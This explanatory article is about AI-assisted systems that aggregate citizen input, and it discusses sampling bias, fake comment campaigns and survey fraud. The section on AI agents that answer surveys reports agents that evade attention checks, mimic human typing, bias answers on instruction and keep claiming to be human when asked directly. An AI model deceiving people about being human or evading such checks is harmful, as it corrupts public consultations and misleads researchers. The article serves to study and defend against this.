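# Intent aggregation systems: how AI combines mass citizen input into shared priorities

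## What these systems do and how they differ from polls and social media feeds

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans which risks of AI mattered most to them. OpenAI had committed to being the audience for the answers. For two weeks, participants compared pairs of statements that completed the sentence "I want to make sure...", and they could add their own. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the result, a ranked list of public concerns.

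Intent aggregation systems collect statements, votes or free-text answers from thousands or millions of people and briefly summarize what those people jointly want. The convener is the body that runs an exercise, sets its question and receives its result. A statement is a short, self-contained text that participants vote on, and a seed statement is one that the convener writes before participants join.

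"Intent aggregation" is a loose label that the people who build these systems rarely use. The founders of All Our Ideas, the platform behind the 2023 exercise, coined "wiki survey", after Wikipedia. Ovadya (2023) proposed "collective response system" in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) uses "collective dialogue system" and places such tools somewhere between surveys and focus groups. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) use "bridging systems" for an overlapping category that also includes social media rankings that favour common ground. These terms are not exact synonyms. For example, a wiki survey lets participants give as many answers as they like, while a collective response system may cap the number.

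The case for building these systems rests on how badly discussion scales. Ovadya points out that a thousand people talking at once in a town hall produce noise, and that a million people speaking in turn would need decades for a single issue. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, add that citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people. Open comment periods on new regulations admit everybody, but participants don't engage with one another, and agencies struggle to find the useful points in masses of near-duplicate text.

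### Ideas, votes and feedback

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, divides a platform's work into three functions that run in a loop. The first is eliciting ideas, in which participants write suggestions, proposals or claims, usually adding to a few seed statements. The second is eliciting attitudes, in which participants approve or disapprove of each other's ideas, as on the open-source platform Polis, or choose between pairs of ideas, as on All Our Ideas. The third is sense-making, in which software analyses the attitudes and summarises the whole discussion on one screen. Participants respond to the summary with new ideas, and the loop repeats until time runs out. Grossi compares the loop to a parliament's rules of order because it determines who says what and when.

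The feedback step is much of what separates the loop from a questionnaire. Without it, someone who has voted on thirty of eight hundred statements has no idea whether the rest of the city agrees. Feedback also lets a convener ask follow-up questions based on the results. In Ovadya's example, five thousand residents first name the biggest challenge facing their city's schools, and the same people then propose solutions to whichever challenge ranked highest.

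The data fit in a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. In the invented example below, about a town centre, 1 means agree, 0 means disagree and a blank means the person never voted on that statement.

| | Run the buses until midnight | Close Market Street to cars | Cut parking charges | Build a second car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | | 0 |
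| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Chloe | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Elif | 0 | | 1 | 1 |

A quarter of these cells are empty. Real matrices are far emptier. With 5,000 participants, 800 statements and 40 votes per person, 95 per cent of the cells stay blank. Grossi explains that people come and go, new statements keep arriving, and past some point nobody can consider them all. A blank doesn't mean "no", and software that counted it as one would give every late statement a very low ranking. Grossi also raises a democratic objection to filling the blanks with estimates, because doing so attributes views to people who never expressed them. Which cells get filled depends on routing, the rule that decides which statement a participant sees next.

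### Four ways of hearing a public

A pollster writes the questions, draws a sample and counts the answers. If the sample is good, the percentages represent the whole population, but respondents can't raise an issue the pollster didn't think of. An election lets every voter take part and its result is binding, but it offers only a handful of options. A voter who cares about buses, rents and schools has to express all three concerns with one mark on a ballot.

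In a collective response system, participants write many of the options themselves, which is why Ovadya calls the process "generative voting". The result is usually not binding. Participants are often whoever turned up, and they may differ from people who stayed away, a distortion called self-selection. These systems can be combined with polling, as in the 2023 exercise for OpenAI, which used a pollster's sample and a wiki survey's open list of options.

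Social media feeds resemble these systems more closely than polls do. Users write posts, other users react, and software uses the reactions to order what each user sees, usually differently for each user. Ovadya notes that Reddit's ranked comments have all three defining properties of a collective response system: participants supply the responses, nobody has to listen to everybody, and a mechanism aggregates the reactions and shares the result. Ovadya also says that Reddit falls short on most of the design principles for such systems. Under these principles, the output should answer a set question and put the group's decision ahead of any individual's enjoyment, the design should help participants understand each other's positions, and every response should have some chance of being heard.

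According to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, deliberative democrats hold that collective decisions draw their legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind them, not from adding up preferences. Advocates of deliberation therefore object to polls, and the same objection applies to these systems. Ovadya largely agrees, because a single round can take five minutes and yields gut opinions, and recommends using the systems alongside citizens' assemblies when the stakes are high and alone for smaller or more frequent decisions.

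### What a feed counts

Most large platforms use engagement ranking, which orders content by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. Suppose four posts about the same town centre circulate, and someone also asks 100 readers whether they approve of each one.

| Post | Replies | Readers who approve, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People who drive into town are selfish | 340 | 18 |
| Close Market Street to cars | 210 | 52 |
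| Run the buses until midnight | 25 | 81 |
| Mend the shelter on Station Road | 6 | 74 |

Ranking by replies puts the insult first and the buses third, while ranking by approval puts the buses first and the insult last. A reply can express agreement, fury or a correction, and a count of replies doesn't distinguish between them.

Twitter's 2023 ranking code gave replies far more weight than likes or retweets. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. The code multiplied these weights by predicted probabilities, so a 1 per cent chance that a reader would reply added as much to a post's score as a 54 per cent chance that the reader would like it. The platform, now called X, released new code in January 2026. A machine-learned model has replaced the hand-built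 features, but PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the platform still ranks everything by predicted engagement.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how engagement ranking changes a reader's timeline. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each, the top ten tweets from the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users rated all the tweets in shuffled order. Compared with the chronological tweets, the engagement-ranked ones expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets typically vary) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Users said they wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but they wanted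 the ranked *political* tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18).

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study captured only a single moment. Later work found a similar pattern in content. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 AI-operated accounts on X in November 2024. Toxic posts were 39.2 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and polarizing posts 32.3 per cent more common. These are relative increases, and toxic posts made up only 3.9 per cent of the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the effect of switching feeds, not of ordering alone.

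It is less clear whether any of this changes people's minds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 finished the study. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching users the other way had no comparable effect, apparently in part because they kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. Neither switch changed affective polarization, the dislike that partisans feel for the other side. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found in simulation that a chronological feed makes the debate as a whole less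 segregated, an effect that measurements of individuals would miss.

A better ranking doesn't have to drive users away, either. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. The alternatives lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny. Daily use fell by a fraction of a minute on Facebook and Reddit and rose by about as much on X.

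For anyone trying to learn what a public wants, the −0.18 figure matters more than the argument about persuasion. A convener who inferred priorities from an engagement-ranked feed would overcount whatever makes people angry. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship both fell, but partisanship fell mainly because people saw fewer tweets from the other political side. Asking each person what they want to see, even if their answers are honest and considered, therefore doesn't by itself identify common ground.

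### From wiki surveys to AI delegates

The first platforms appeared in the early 2010s. All Our Ideas was running by 2010 and hosted about 5,000 surveys in its first four years. Three founders built Polis in 2012, in the aftermath of Occupy Wall Street and the Arab Spring. Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations later used in peace processes, followed in 2013. Polis became the best known, largely through Taiwan, where the citizen-led vTaiwan process used it to gather views on digital legislation. Polis groups participants who vote alike and looks for statements that all the groups accept, which researchers call bridging. By August 2026, Polis had been used enough that *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) could examine 119 of its conversations.

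These early systems worked mainly on votes, so people still had to read the text. From about 2022, language models (AI systems that read and write text) began to take over that work by summarising answers and drafting statements. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) examined whether democracies should let them. Enríquez and colleagues cite it as arguing that language models belong in informal public discussion and should be kept at a distance from formal decisions. Governments have meanwhile gone ahead with using them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* draws on 50 cases from 22 countries and lists sense-making among nine uses of AI in public participation.

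Grossi is wary of using language models to summarize citizen input, arguing that nobody can in practice replicate the computation behind a summary, so nobody can properly justify it to a participant who objects. That seems too strong for models with downloadable weights, which a city could rerun on its own machines. But getting the same summary twice would still not explain why a particular complaint is missing from it.

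In 2025 and 2026, attention moved to AI delegates, agents that learn one person's views and take part in a discussion on that person's behalf. Speaking for the Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the OpenAI exercise, Siddarth (2025) proposed personal agents as democratic infrastructure in *AI + Democracy*, arguing that interactions between AI agents will grow much faster than governance can. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support citizens rather than replace them, because only people who take part themselves change their minds and gain empathy. The disagreement is about what participation is for. A faithful delegate loses little of participation's value if that value lies mainly in learning accurately what people want, but loses most of it if the value lies in how discussion affects the people who take part.

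### Agreement, representation and priority

"What people jointly want" can mean at least three things, and the town-centre matrix is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the convener has room to report only one or two statements.

If the aim is agreement, late buses are the best candidate because they have support from both sides of the argument about cars. They have the same approval rate as the closure of Market Street, three out of four votes cast. But Dev opposes the closure, which Ana, Ben and Chloe support, and he joins Ana and Ben in supporting the buses.

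Representation gives a different answer. Reporting the two most approved statements, the buses and the closure, would leave Elif with nothing she voted for. The only pair that certainly gives all five people something they support is the closure of Market Street together with cheaper parking, which are precisely the two statements that the camps fight over. As a portrait of the town that pair is accurate, and as a list of common ground it is useless. (Had Chloe voted for the buses, buses and parking would have worked as well. One blank cell can change the answer.)

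Neither calculation shows priorities. All five might welcome late buses and still put them far behind flood defences, because people can agree with any number of statements and an "agree" doesn't record how much each one matters to them. Pairwise comparison, the All Our Ideas method, does make people choose. But agree votes show the absolute level of support for a statement, as *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) observes, whereas pairwise choices show only that people prefer it to the alternatives. A statement can win most of its comparisons because the others are worse. The list from the 2023 exercise is a pairwise ranking. Its top entry is the concern that beat the others most reliably, but OpenAI cannot tell from the ranking alone whether people who usually disagree with each other would endorse it.

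## Choosing whom to hear and keeping out fake participants

Every result in a vote matrix depends on whose rows the matrix contains. If Elif had stayed at home, the town-centre exercise would have shown nobody against the late buses and nobody in favour of a second car park. A convener largely determines whose votes are included before voting starts, by choosing whom to invite. The problem comes up again afterwards if a few hundred of the rows turn out to be fake.

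### Open invitations, samples and mixtures

The cheapest way to recruit participants is to publish a link and let anyone join. People with a direct stake can take part without waiting for an invitation. Many government consultations start this way, including Engaged California, the state's online discussion programme. Turnout can be high. In 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, held an online town hall with help from Jigsaw, a technology unit within Google. Berkness (2025) reports in *AI-Powered Polling Project Seeks to Map American Voices Before 250th Anniversary* that about 8,000 people took part, or one resident in ten, while Albergotti (2025) puts the number at 4,000 in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling*. Even by the higher figure, nine in ten residents did not take part, and those who did were not chosen at random.

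For a random sample, the convener draws names from a list, such as a postal address file or an electoral roll, and only those people may join. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, which justifies reporting a margin of error. Quota sampling is a cheaper substitute. A recruitment firm takes whomever it can reach until it has the right numbers of women, pensioners or Republicans. The totals then match the population, but the pensioners who answer online surveys may differ from those who don't.

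Recruitment often mixes methods. Pell Center's *AAPOR Methodology Statement August 2024* (2024) describes a survey of 2,734 registered American voters by the firm Embold Research. Of these, 1,878 came through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and 856 through text messages to phone numbers on the voter file. The firm chose which numbers to text, while the people recruited through advertisements had to notice one and click on it.

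A convener can also let anyone write statements and then have a random sample vote on them. The open phase brings in unexpected complaints, and the percentages come from people who didn't volunteer themselves. If the open participants vote too, the gap between the two groups on the same statement directly measures self-selection. This design requires a second round of recruitment, and some volunteers resent learning that their votes don't count towards the headline figure. An organised group can still fill the list with its own statements, although it can't vote them up.

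Random selection doesn't eliminate self-selection, because people can ignore the invitation letter. Leaving the topic out of the letter helps, since supporters of a particular measure then have no special reason to reply.

### How a divided town can look 75 per cent in favour

Suppose a town has 40,000 adults, and half of them want to close Market Street to cars. The council publishes a link. Supporters are keen, and 3 per cent of them take part, which brings in 600 people. Most opponents haven't heard of the plan, and only 1 per cent of them take part, which brings in 200. The council sees 600 out of 800 in favour, or 75 per cent.

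The usual margin of error for 800 answers is about three percentage points, so the council might announce that support lies between 72 and 78 per cent. A bigger turnout wouldn't correct the error. If both participation rates tripled, 2,400 people would take part and the margin would shrink, but apparent support would still be 75 per cent instead of the true 50. In an evenly divided town, apparent support depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If supporters are *r* times as likely as opponents to take part, apparent support is *r*/(*r* + 1).

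Weighting is the standard way to correct for participants who don't match the town's population. The convener compares participants with the census and gives each person a weight equal to their group's share of the town divided by its share of the participants. Suppose half the town's residents rent their homes and half own them. The three invented cases below all have the same raw result, 600 for and 200 against.

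| True opinion and turnout | Support among renters who took part | Support among owners who took part | Result after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of renters and 10% of owners want the closure; renters take part at 3.25% and owners at 0.75%, whatever their view | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Half of each group wants it; supporters take part at 3% and opponents at 1% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% of renters and 30% of owners want it; supporters take part at 3% and opponents at 1% | 88% | 56% | 72% |

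In the top row, weighting recovers the true 50 per cent exactly. Renters make up 650 of the 800 participants, so each renter counts as 0.62 of a person and each owner as 2.67. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because 150 owners now represent half the town. The 800 weighted answers carry about as much information as 490 unweighted ones.

In the middle row, housing is unrelated to opinion, so weighting by it changes nothing. In the bottom row, housing is quite strongly related to opinion, yet weighting removes only 3 of the 25 points of error. A trait must be related to opinion for weighting to help at all, but it must also account for the difference in turnout, so that within each group the people who took part resemble those who didn't.

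The council sees 56 per cent support among owners and can't tell from its own data that the true figure is 30. Pollsters often weight by past vote for this reason, since a person's last vote is more closely related to their opinion than their age or housing is, and the official count provides the correct total.

### We the People

The Napolitan Institute, which the pollster Scott Rasmussen founded in 2024, set out to recruit a group that mirrored the US population. Its project with Jigsaw, We the People, was an online conversation about freedom and equality ahead of the country's 250th anniversary. Rasmussen reports 2,409 participants, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts, in *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (Townhall, 2026).

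This was a quota sample. The recruitment firm Rep Data sought a mix of US citizens that matched census data on sex, age, race and political affiliation, according to Power 107's *AI polling*, a news report on the project. All participants were paid and knew the project's purpose and AI's role in it. They had to agree to three rounds of questions over about five weeks in September and October 2025, which will have put off some people more than others.

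Participants answered broad questions in their own words, and Jigsaw's software wrote follow-up questions based on their answers. They then read other people's answers, responded to them and voted them up or down. They also reacted to historic statements about freedom and equality. The Napolitan Institute (2025) counted over 1.6 million words and 2,700 hours of participation, or roughly 660 words and 67 minutes per participant.

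Under human oversight, AI models condensed this material into short propositions for a final vote. A proposition entered the declaration if participants from at least two-thirds of the districts approved it. Rasmussen presented the declaration in April 2026. Most of its 27 statements had more than 80 per cent agreement, including "The law should apply to everyone in the same way".

The district rule is less demanding than it looks, because for ideas with evenly spread support it amounts to a national threshold of about 60 per cent. Suppose a district approves a statement when at least three of its five participants do. If 60 per cent of people everywhere like the statement, chance alone will produce a majority in about 68 per cent of districts, which is enough for it to pass. At 80 per cent support, about 94 per cent of districts approve. The rule would be stricter for an idea popular only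 in some regions, though five people are far too few to measure opinion in any single district.

Rasmussen concluded that America is a "10-10-80 nation", with a small group at each end rejecting its founding ideals and 80 per cent in the middle who hate the political fighting. The declaration can't support that, because a procedure that publishes only widely approved statements will produce a list of them in almost any country, however divided. A woman at the launch made a similar point when she asked where the participants would stand on gun control, immigration and January 6. Rasmussen replied that participants had been shocked by how much common ground they found, which didn't answer her question.

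In the best-known result, the share of participants who said they felt heard by other Americans rose from 40 per cent before the conversation to 68 per cent afterwards. Jigsaw's chief executive, Yasmin Green, gave these figures to Albergotti, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* also lists them. The Napolitan Institute reports that 94 per cent felt represented in the conversation. According to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, nearly 80 per cent felt they better understood other people's points of view.

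These numbers all come from the two organisations that built and ran the project, and neither describes a control group. Dropouts could hardly explain the whole rise. If 1,000 people had started, 412 of the 600 who didn't feel heard would have had to leave for the share to reach 68 per cent. But participants may have answered favourably out of politeness to a host who was paying them. After an hour of exchanging views with strangers, they may also have taken "other Americans" to mean those strangers. A control group that spent the same hour on an ordinary survey would show how much of the 28-point rise came from the conversation. Using a control group is feasible. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, also from October 2025, compared 202 participants across the country with 273 people in a control group.

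### Fake comments and organised campaigns

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

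Fake comments to the FCC came from both sides of the net neutrality debate. About 8.5 million came from a secret $4.2 million campaign by the broadband industry in favour of repeal. The industry hired marketing firms to attract real supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all the firms made up the responses instead, according to passages of the Attorney General's report quoted in Common Dreams (2021). Three of the firms paid $4.4 million in penalties. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. On the side opposing repeal, one college student in California submitted about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

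The industry paid about 50 cents for each fabricated comment. Schneier on Security (2021), security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, said the attack was discovered because it was crude, and warned that AI would make it possible to generate comments that seem genuine in bulk.

A case in California seemed at first to support this. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with a handful for a typical agenda item. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform.

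That headline goes beyond what anyone has established. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. The company said it had contacted over half a million people in the region, so 20,000 replies would be a response rate of 4 per cent, which real people could easily supply. The regulator's staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Only five answered; two confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical, the true share of senders who knew nothing about their emails could be anything from about 15 to 95 per cent. The emails also may not have decided the vote, since almost 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court.

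A convener should delete any email sent under a stranger's name, because that is fraud. Persuading 20,000 real people to click a button is ordinary politics, and their views deserve a hearing. But even when the participants are real, a convener who reads the total as a measure of public opinion makes the Market Street mistake, because a campaign with a budget raises one side's turnout.

### AI agents that answer surveys

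Open comment periods have always been easy to flood, and surveys are vulnerable too. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed questions designed to catch inattentive people. Surveys had seemed safer because machines were expected to fail those questions. A prompt of about 500 words gave the agent an age, income, education, state and political party, and the software kept track of its earlier answers. It simulated reading times and mouse movements and typed letter by letter, with typos.

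Westwood gave the agent 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and it passed 99.8 per cent of the 6,000 trials. Some researchers set "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The agent declined 97.7 per cent of these. Adding one sentence to the prompt biased its answers. When Westwood told it to favour Republicans, the Republican share of answers to a question about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38 to 97 per cent, while its reported party affiliations hardly changed.

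A few fake respondents can change the result of a close poll. Westwood analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led.

This experiment showed that an agent can complete a survey once it has the link. It didn't show that anyone could get hundreds of agents onto a commercial panel, where accounts have histories and the company looks for odd patterns across surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Reply to Westwood* and also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code. The objection is sound, although one coauthor works for Prolific, a survey platform with an obvious interest in the matter, and another used to advise it.

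Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, give better evidence of how common AI respondents are. They put 12 detection tests into a survey and gave it to AI agents, to 211 people they watched in person, and to respondents on seven platforms. Seven of the tests were useless because agents passed them or too many humans failed them. The other five, which included checks of typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only software would read, caught every agent that ran on its own with a general prompt and wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of the people watched in person. On the platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026.

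Some of those failures will come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study, paid for by Prolific, that flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Much of what looks like automation is people working for money. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey accounts, whose buyers may speak little English.

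Zhang and colleagues also asked for an agent built with full knowledge of their tests, and it was never caught. It cost $6.23 a survey when a participant earned $1, so using it to collect survey fees would lose money, which they find somewhat reassuring. But someone who wants to sway a city's priorities isn't after the fee, and at that price 52 fake respondents would cost $324, plus the cost of obtaining the accounts.

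For systems that collect free text, real participants who let a chatbot write their answers may be a bigger problem than fake participants. Such participants may vote sincerely, but the chatbot supplies the wording and perhaps the reasons. This differs from using an AI delegate that works openly and with the person's consent. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34 per cent of respondents on Prolific admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily spot naive use of a chatbot but do little better than guessing against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural cues worked clearly better than the best text detector.

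### What the defences cost

Sampling by invitation is the strongest defence against fake participants, because a fake account can't join unless the convener happens to draw it. Westwood thinks surveys that recruit by postal address or random dialling are probably immune, and that those with open enrolment are the most exposed. However, sampling by invitation also excludes everyone who isn't drawn, including the people with the most to say.

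The convener can control who takes part by mailing an invitation code to each selected person, or to every household. The platform accepts each code only once. People without a fixed address don't receive a code, and people who have just moved may not either. The codes also link participants' political opinions to their addresses unless the convener destroys the list that matches codes to addresses.

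Identity checks go further by asking for a passport, a voter registration or a bank login. They would have stopped most of the 2017 fraud, but they also exclude people without papers. Checks against the electoral roll exclude residents who are too young to vote or aren't citizens. Council tenants or public employees may keep quiet if they have to criticise their landlord or employer under their own name, which biases the result without showing up in the data. A leak would also reveal participants' opinions alongside their names.

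Proof of personhood tries to avoid that register by giving each person a credential that shows they are one distinct human being without showing which one. An issuer checks the person once and signs a digital token without being able to read it, and the platform accepts each token once, so neither can connect a name to a vote. The issuer still needs a way to check people. The World project, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans irises, and many people will refuse that. The credential also doesn't stop people from letting others use it. If people sell their survey accounts, they can sell their tokens, and a verified human can still have an AI agent fill in the answers. When people helped the ChatGPT Atlas agent through the survey that Zhang and colleagues designed, a third of its attempts passed every test.

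Rate limits cap how many statements or votes one account, device or internet address can submit in an hour. They cost almost nothing and stop the simplest mass submissions, such as the batch of emails that reached the South Coast regulator from one address under different names. But they can also block real people who share a connection or device, as in a library, a student residence or a family with one phone, and a competent attacker can evade them by renting thousands of addresses.

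Routing gives some protection against fake accounts without extra measures. In the matrix of 5,000 participants, 800 statements and 40 votes per participant, a statement collects 250 votes on average. If participants can choose what to vote on, 125 fake accounts are enough to raise agreement with a statement from 50 to 67 per cent. If the platform picks statements at random and limits everyone to 40 votes, each account has a one-in-twenty chance of seeing the target statement, so the attacker needs about 2,500 accounts. Without the limit, the accounts can keep voting until the target statement comes up.

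Coordinated voting is hard to detect. One method is to look for accounts with identical votes, but in the same matrix two participants have voted on only two of the same statements on average, which is too few for a match to mean anything. To use this method, a convener has to show everyone a common set of statements. With 30 common statements, and a 60 per cent chance that two strangers agree on each one independently, one would expect only about three identical pairs among 5,000 people, so two hundred matching accounts would be alarming. But people's opinions on different statements are correlated, and union members who have all read the same leaflet may vote alike on the same evening. Software that deletes matching accounts can therefore penalise real people for being organised.

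Tests for AI can also wrongly flag real people. Suppose 50 of 5,000 participants are AI agents and the tests catch every one. At the 2.4 per cent error rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, the tests would also flag about 119 real people, so seven in ten of those flagged would be human. The tests would flag some people repeatedly, because screen readers for the blind may read transparent text aloud and dictation software produces unusual typing patterns. Recording keystrokes is also surveillance, and participants might reasonably object to it. A flag justifies a second check, such as a phone call, but is a poor reason for deletion.

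Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and helps a little. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that explicit instructions had less effect than some other measures but still recommends them, along with keystroke tracking. In its tests, AI agents often disclosed that they were AI and refused surveys not meant for them. But an operator can easily override this behavior. When Westwood told agents to pose as human and then asked them directly, the main model and seven of nine others kept pretending.

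Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests and keep adding new ones, because an agent that knows the exact tests can evade them. Academics can do this, but a city council that rejects residents based on secret tests will have trouble defending itself when one of them complains.

### Signs of manipulation in the data

No single pattern proves manipulation, and nearly all of them have an innocent explanation that a convener should rule out before removing anyone.

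| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Far more submissions than usual, or a burst within a few hours | A news story, or a link in a popular neighbourhood group |
| Many names behind one email or internet address | A library, workplace or shared household |
| Near-identical wording | A template from a campaign with real members |
| Accounts that vote on one statement and leave | People who came for the one issue they care about |
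| Unusually fast or even typing, or long pasted answers | Dictation, or notes that the person wrote beforehand |
| Stated identity and opinions that don't fit together | A local issue that cuts across party lines |
| Text that makes no sense for its recipient | A badly made template |
| Supposed senders who deny having written | Someone who has forgotten, or another member of the household |

The South Coast regulator saw several of these warning signs at once. The emails came in high volume and shared an address, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written. Denials from the supposed senders are the most telling sign, but only if enough people answer, so the agency should contact a random selection of them by more than one route.

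Mismatches between respondents' stated identities and their opinions could reveal an attack like Westwood's. When told to favour Republicans, about three in ten of the agents still called themselves Democrats, and almost all of them chose the Republican candidate. A few dozen such answers would barely change a sample's overall make-up, but they would stand out in a table of votes by party.

A convener who is still unsure whether some accounts are fake can publish the result with and without them. If removing 150 of 950 participants moves support for a statement from 62 to 60 per cent, the dispute hardly matters. If it moves support from 55 to 48 per cent, the convener needs to find out who is behind those accounts before anyone acts on the figure.

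## Collecting statements and votes when nobody can read everything

Recruiting more people brings a convener more votes, but the newcomers also write statements, which gives everyone more to vote on without making them willing to vote more. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* that the number of statements in Polis data grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants.

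In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Lodewijk Gelauff used 6,540,474 votes from 119 Polis conversations to measure how thinly votes are spread across statements. The median conversation ran for 11 days and had 332 participants and 128 statements. Its participants cast an average of 32.5 votes each, and the typical statement received about 80 votes. Even if those 80 voters were a random sample of the population, the margin of error would be plus or minus 11 percentage points. Conversations with 10 per cent more statements received only about 2 per cent more votes per person.

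Some people vote far more than others. When Gelauff pooled all the participants, the median person cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. A tenth cast 136 or more, and a quarter cast six or fewer. Polis normally places people in an opinion group only after they cast seven votes, so many in that bottom quarter were left out of the main result. About 8.5 per cent came back for a second session, though Polis identifies people by a browser cookie and misses anyone who returns on a different device. Gelauff found the conversations by searching the web, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them, so these figures describe that sample rather than all use of Polis.

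A convener can calculate how many statements the available votes will cover. In the median conversation, 332 people cast 32.5 votes each, or about 10,800 in total. A margin of error of five percentage points requires about 385 votes per statement, so those votes would cover 28 statements, but the median conversation had 128.

### Claims about millions

The largest Polis conversation in Gelauff's dataset had 33,547 participants. Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement, held it in 2018 to ask early supporters what the movement should stand for, and they cast over two million votes, a quarter of them on the first day. The 119 conversations in the dataset had about 113,600 participants in total, counting people once for each conversation they joined. No public index of Polis conversations exists, so the dataset may be missing a larger one. Other platforms have reached more people. *Polis* (Small,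 Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' own account of the software, describes Make.org consultations of hundreds of thousands of people in France.

The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, makes a narrower claim in *Scale*. It expects the method to work for 100,000 people as it does for 100, and identifies the number of statements as the tightest limit. The arithmetic supports the second point. At the median conversation's ratios, a million participants would write about 386,000 statements, and each statement would still get only about 80 votes. If the platform showed statements at random, about 21 people in the median conversation would have voted on both statements in any given pair, but with a million participants, the chance that even one person had done so would be under 1 per cent.

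The Computational Democracy Project's *Millions of Participants* acknowledges that such an exercise would be "of dubious benefit" and says that a random sample of 2,000 to 10,000 people gives a robust dataset. That is true only if the list of statements is short. If 2,000 people cast 32 votes each, 100 statements would get an average of 640 votes each, but 800 statements would get only 80.

Another option is to let participants choose their topics. In a developer discussion in July 2025, Polis co-founder Colin Megill called this the only path to conversations with millions of statements. He suggested a mix in which about 30 per cent of the statements a person sees come from topics they picked, 30 per cent are important to the whole conversation, and 30 per cent come from the existing weighted draw. Votes would then be dense enough within each topic to analyse. But people who choose "parking"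 are mostly drivers, so self-selection would return within each topic, even if the convener had worked hard to keep it out of recruitment.

### What people write and how they vote

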